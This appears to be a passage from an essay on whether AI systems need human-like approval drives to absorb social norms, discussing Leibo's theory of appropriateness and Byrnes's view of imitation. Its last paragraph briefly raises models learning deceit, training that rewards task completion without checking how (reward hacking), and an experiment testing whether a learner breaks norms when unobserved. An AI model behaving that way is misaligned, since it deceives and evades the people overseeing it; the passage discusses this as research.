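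Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness (*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, 2024) suggests that humans may not need a special drive either. The 2026 version proposes that people act by continuing patterns. If so, a wedding guest might stand when everyone else does because standing continues the pattern, without first imagining that anyone will approve.

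The disagreement is about whether predicting what people do is enough to make someone do it. For a language model, prediction is nearly enough, because it writes the words it predicts. Byrnes thinks a person can predict that everyone else will stand and still stay seated. He thinks people imitate others only because they want to, perhaps because they admire them or want the same thing. If he is right, the success of language models doesn't show that a brain-like machine would absorb norms in the same way. But a designer could build a machine whose predictions guide its actions more directly than they do in Byrnes's model of the brain.

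*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current systems' success in handling unfamiliar situations is reassuring. If they manage this with alien drives, human-like ones may not be necessary for acceptable behaviour. But the paper acknowledges that less human-like motives make it harder for people to predict what a machine will do in a new situation.

A machine that learns norms by continuing patterns will also learn patterns of cruelty and deceit, and it may have no human example to follow when it can do things no person could. Later training could weaken what it has learned, for instance if developers reward it for finishing tasks without checking how it finished them. To test whether approval drives add anything, researchers could give two otherwise identical learners the same upbringing but build the drives into only one. They could then give each learner a chance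 to profit from breaking a norm when it had good reason to think nobody would find out.
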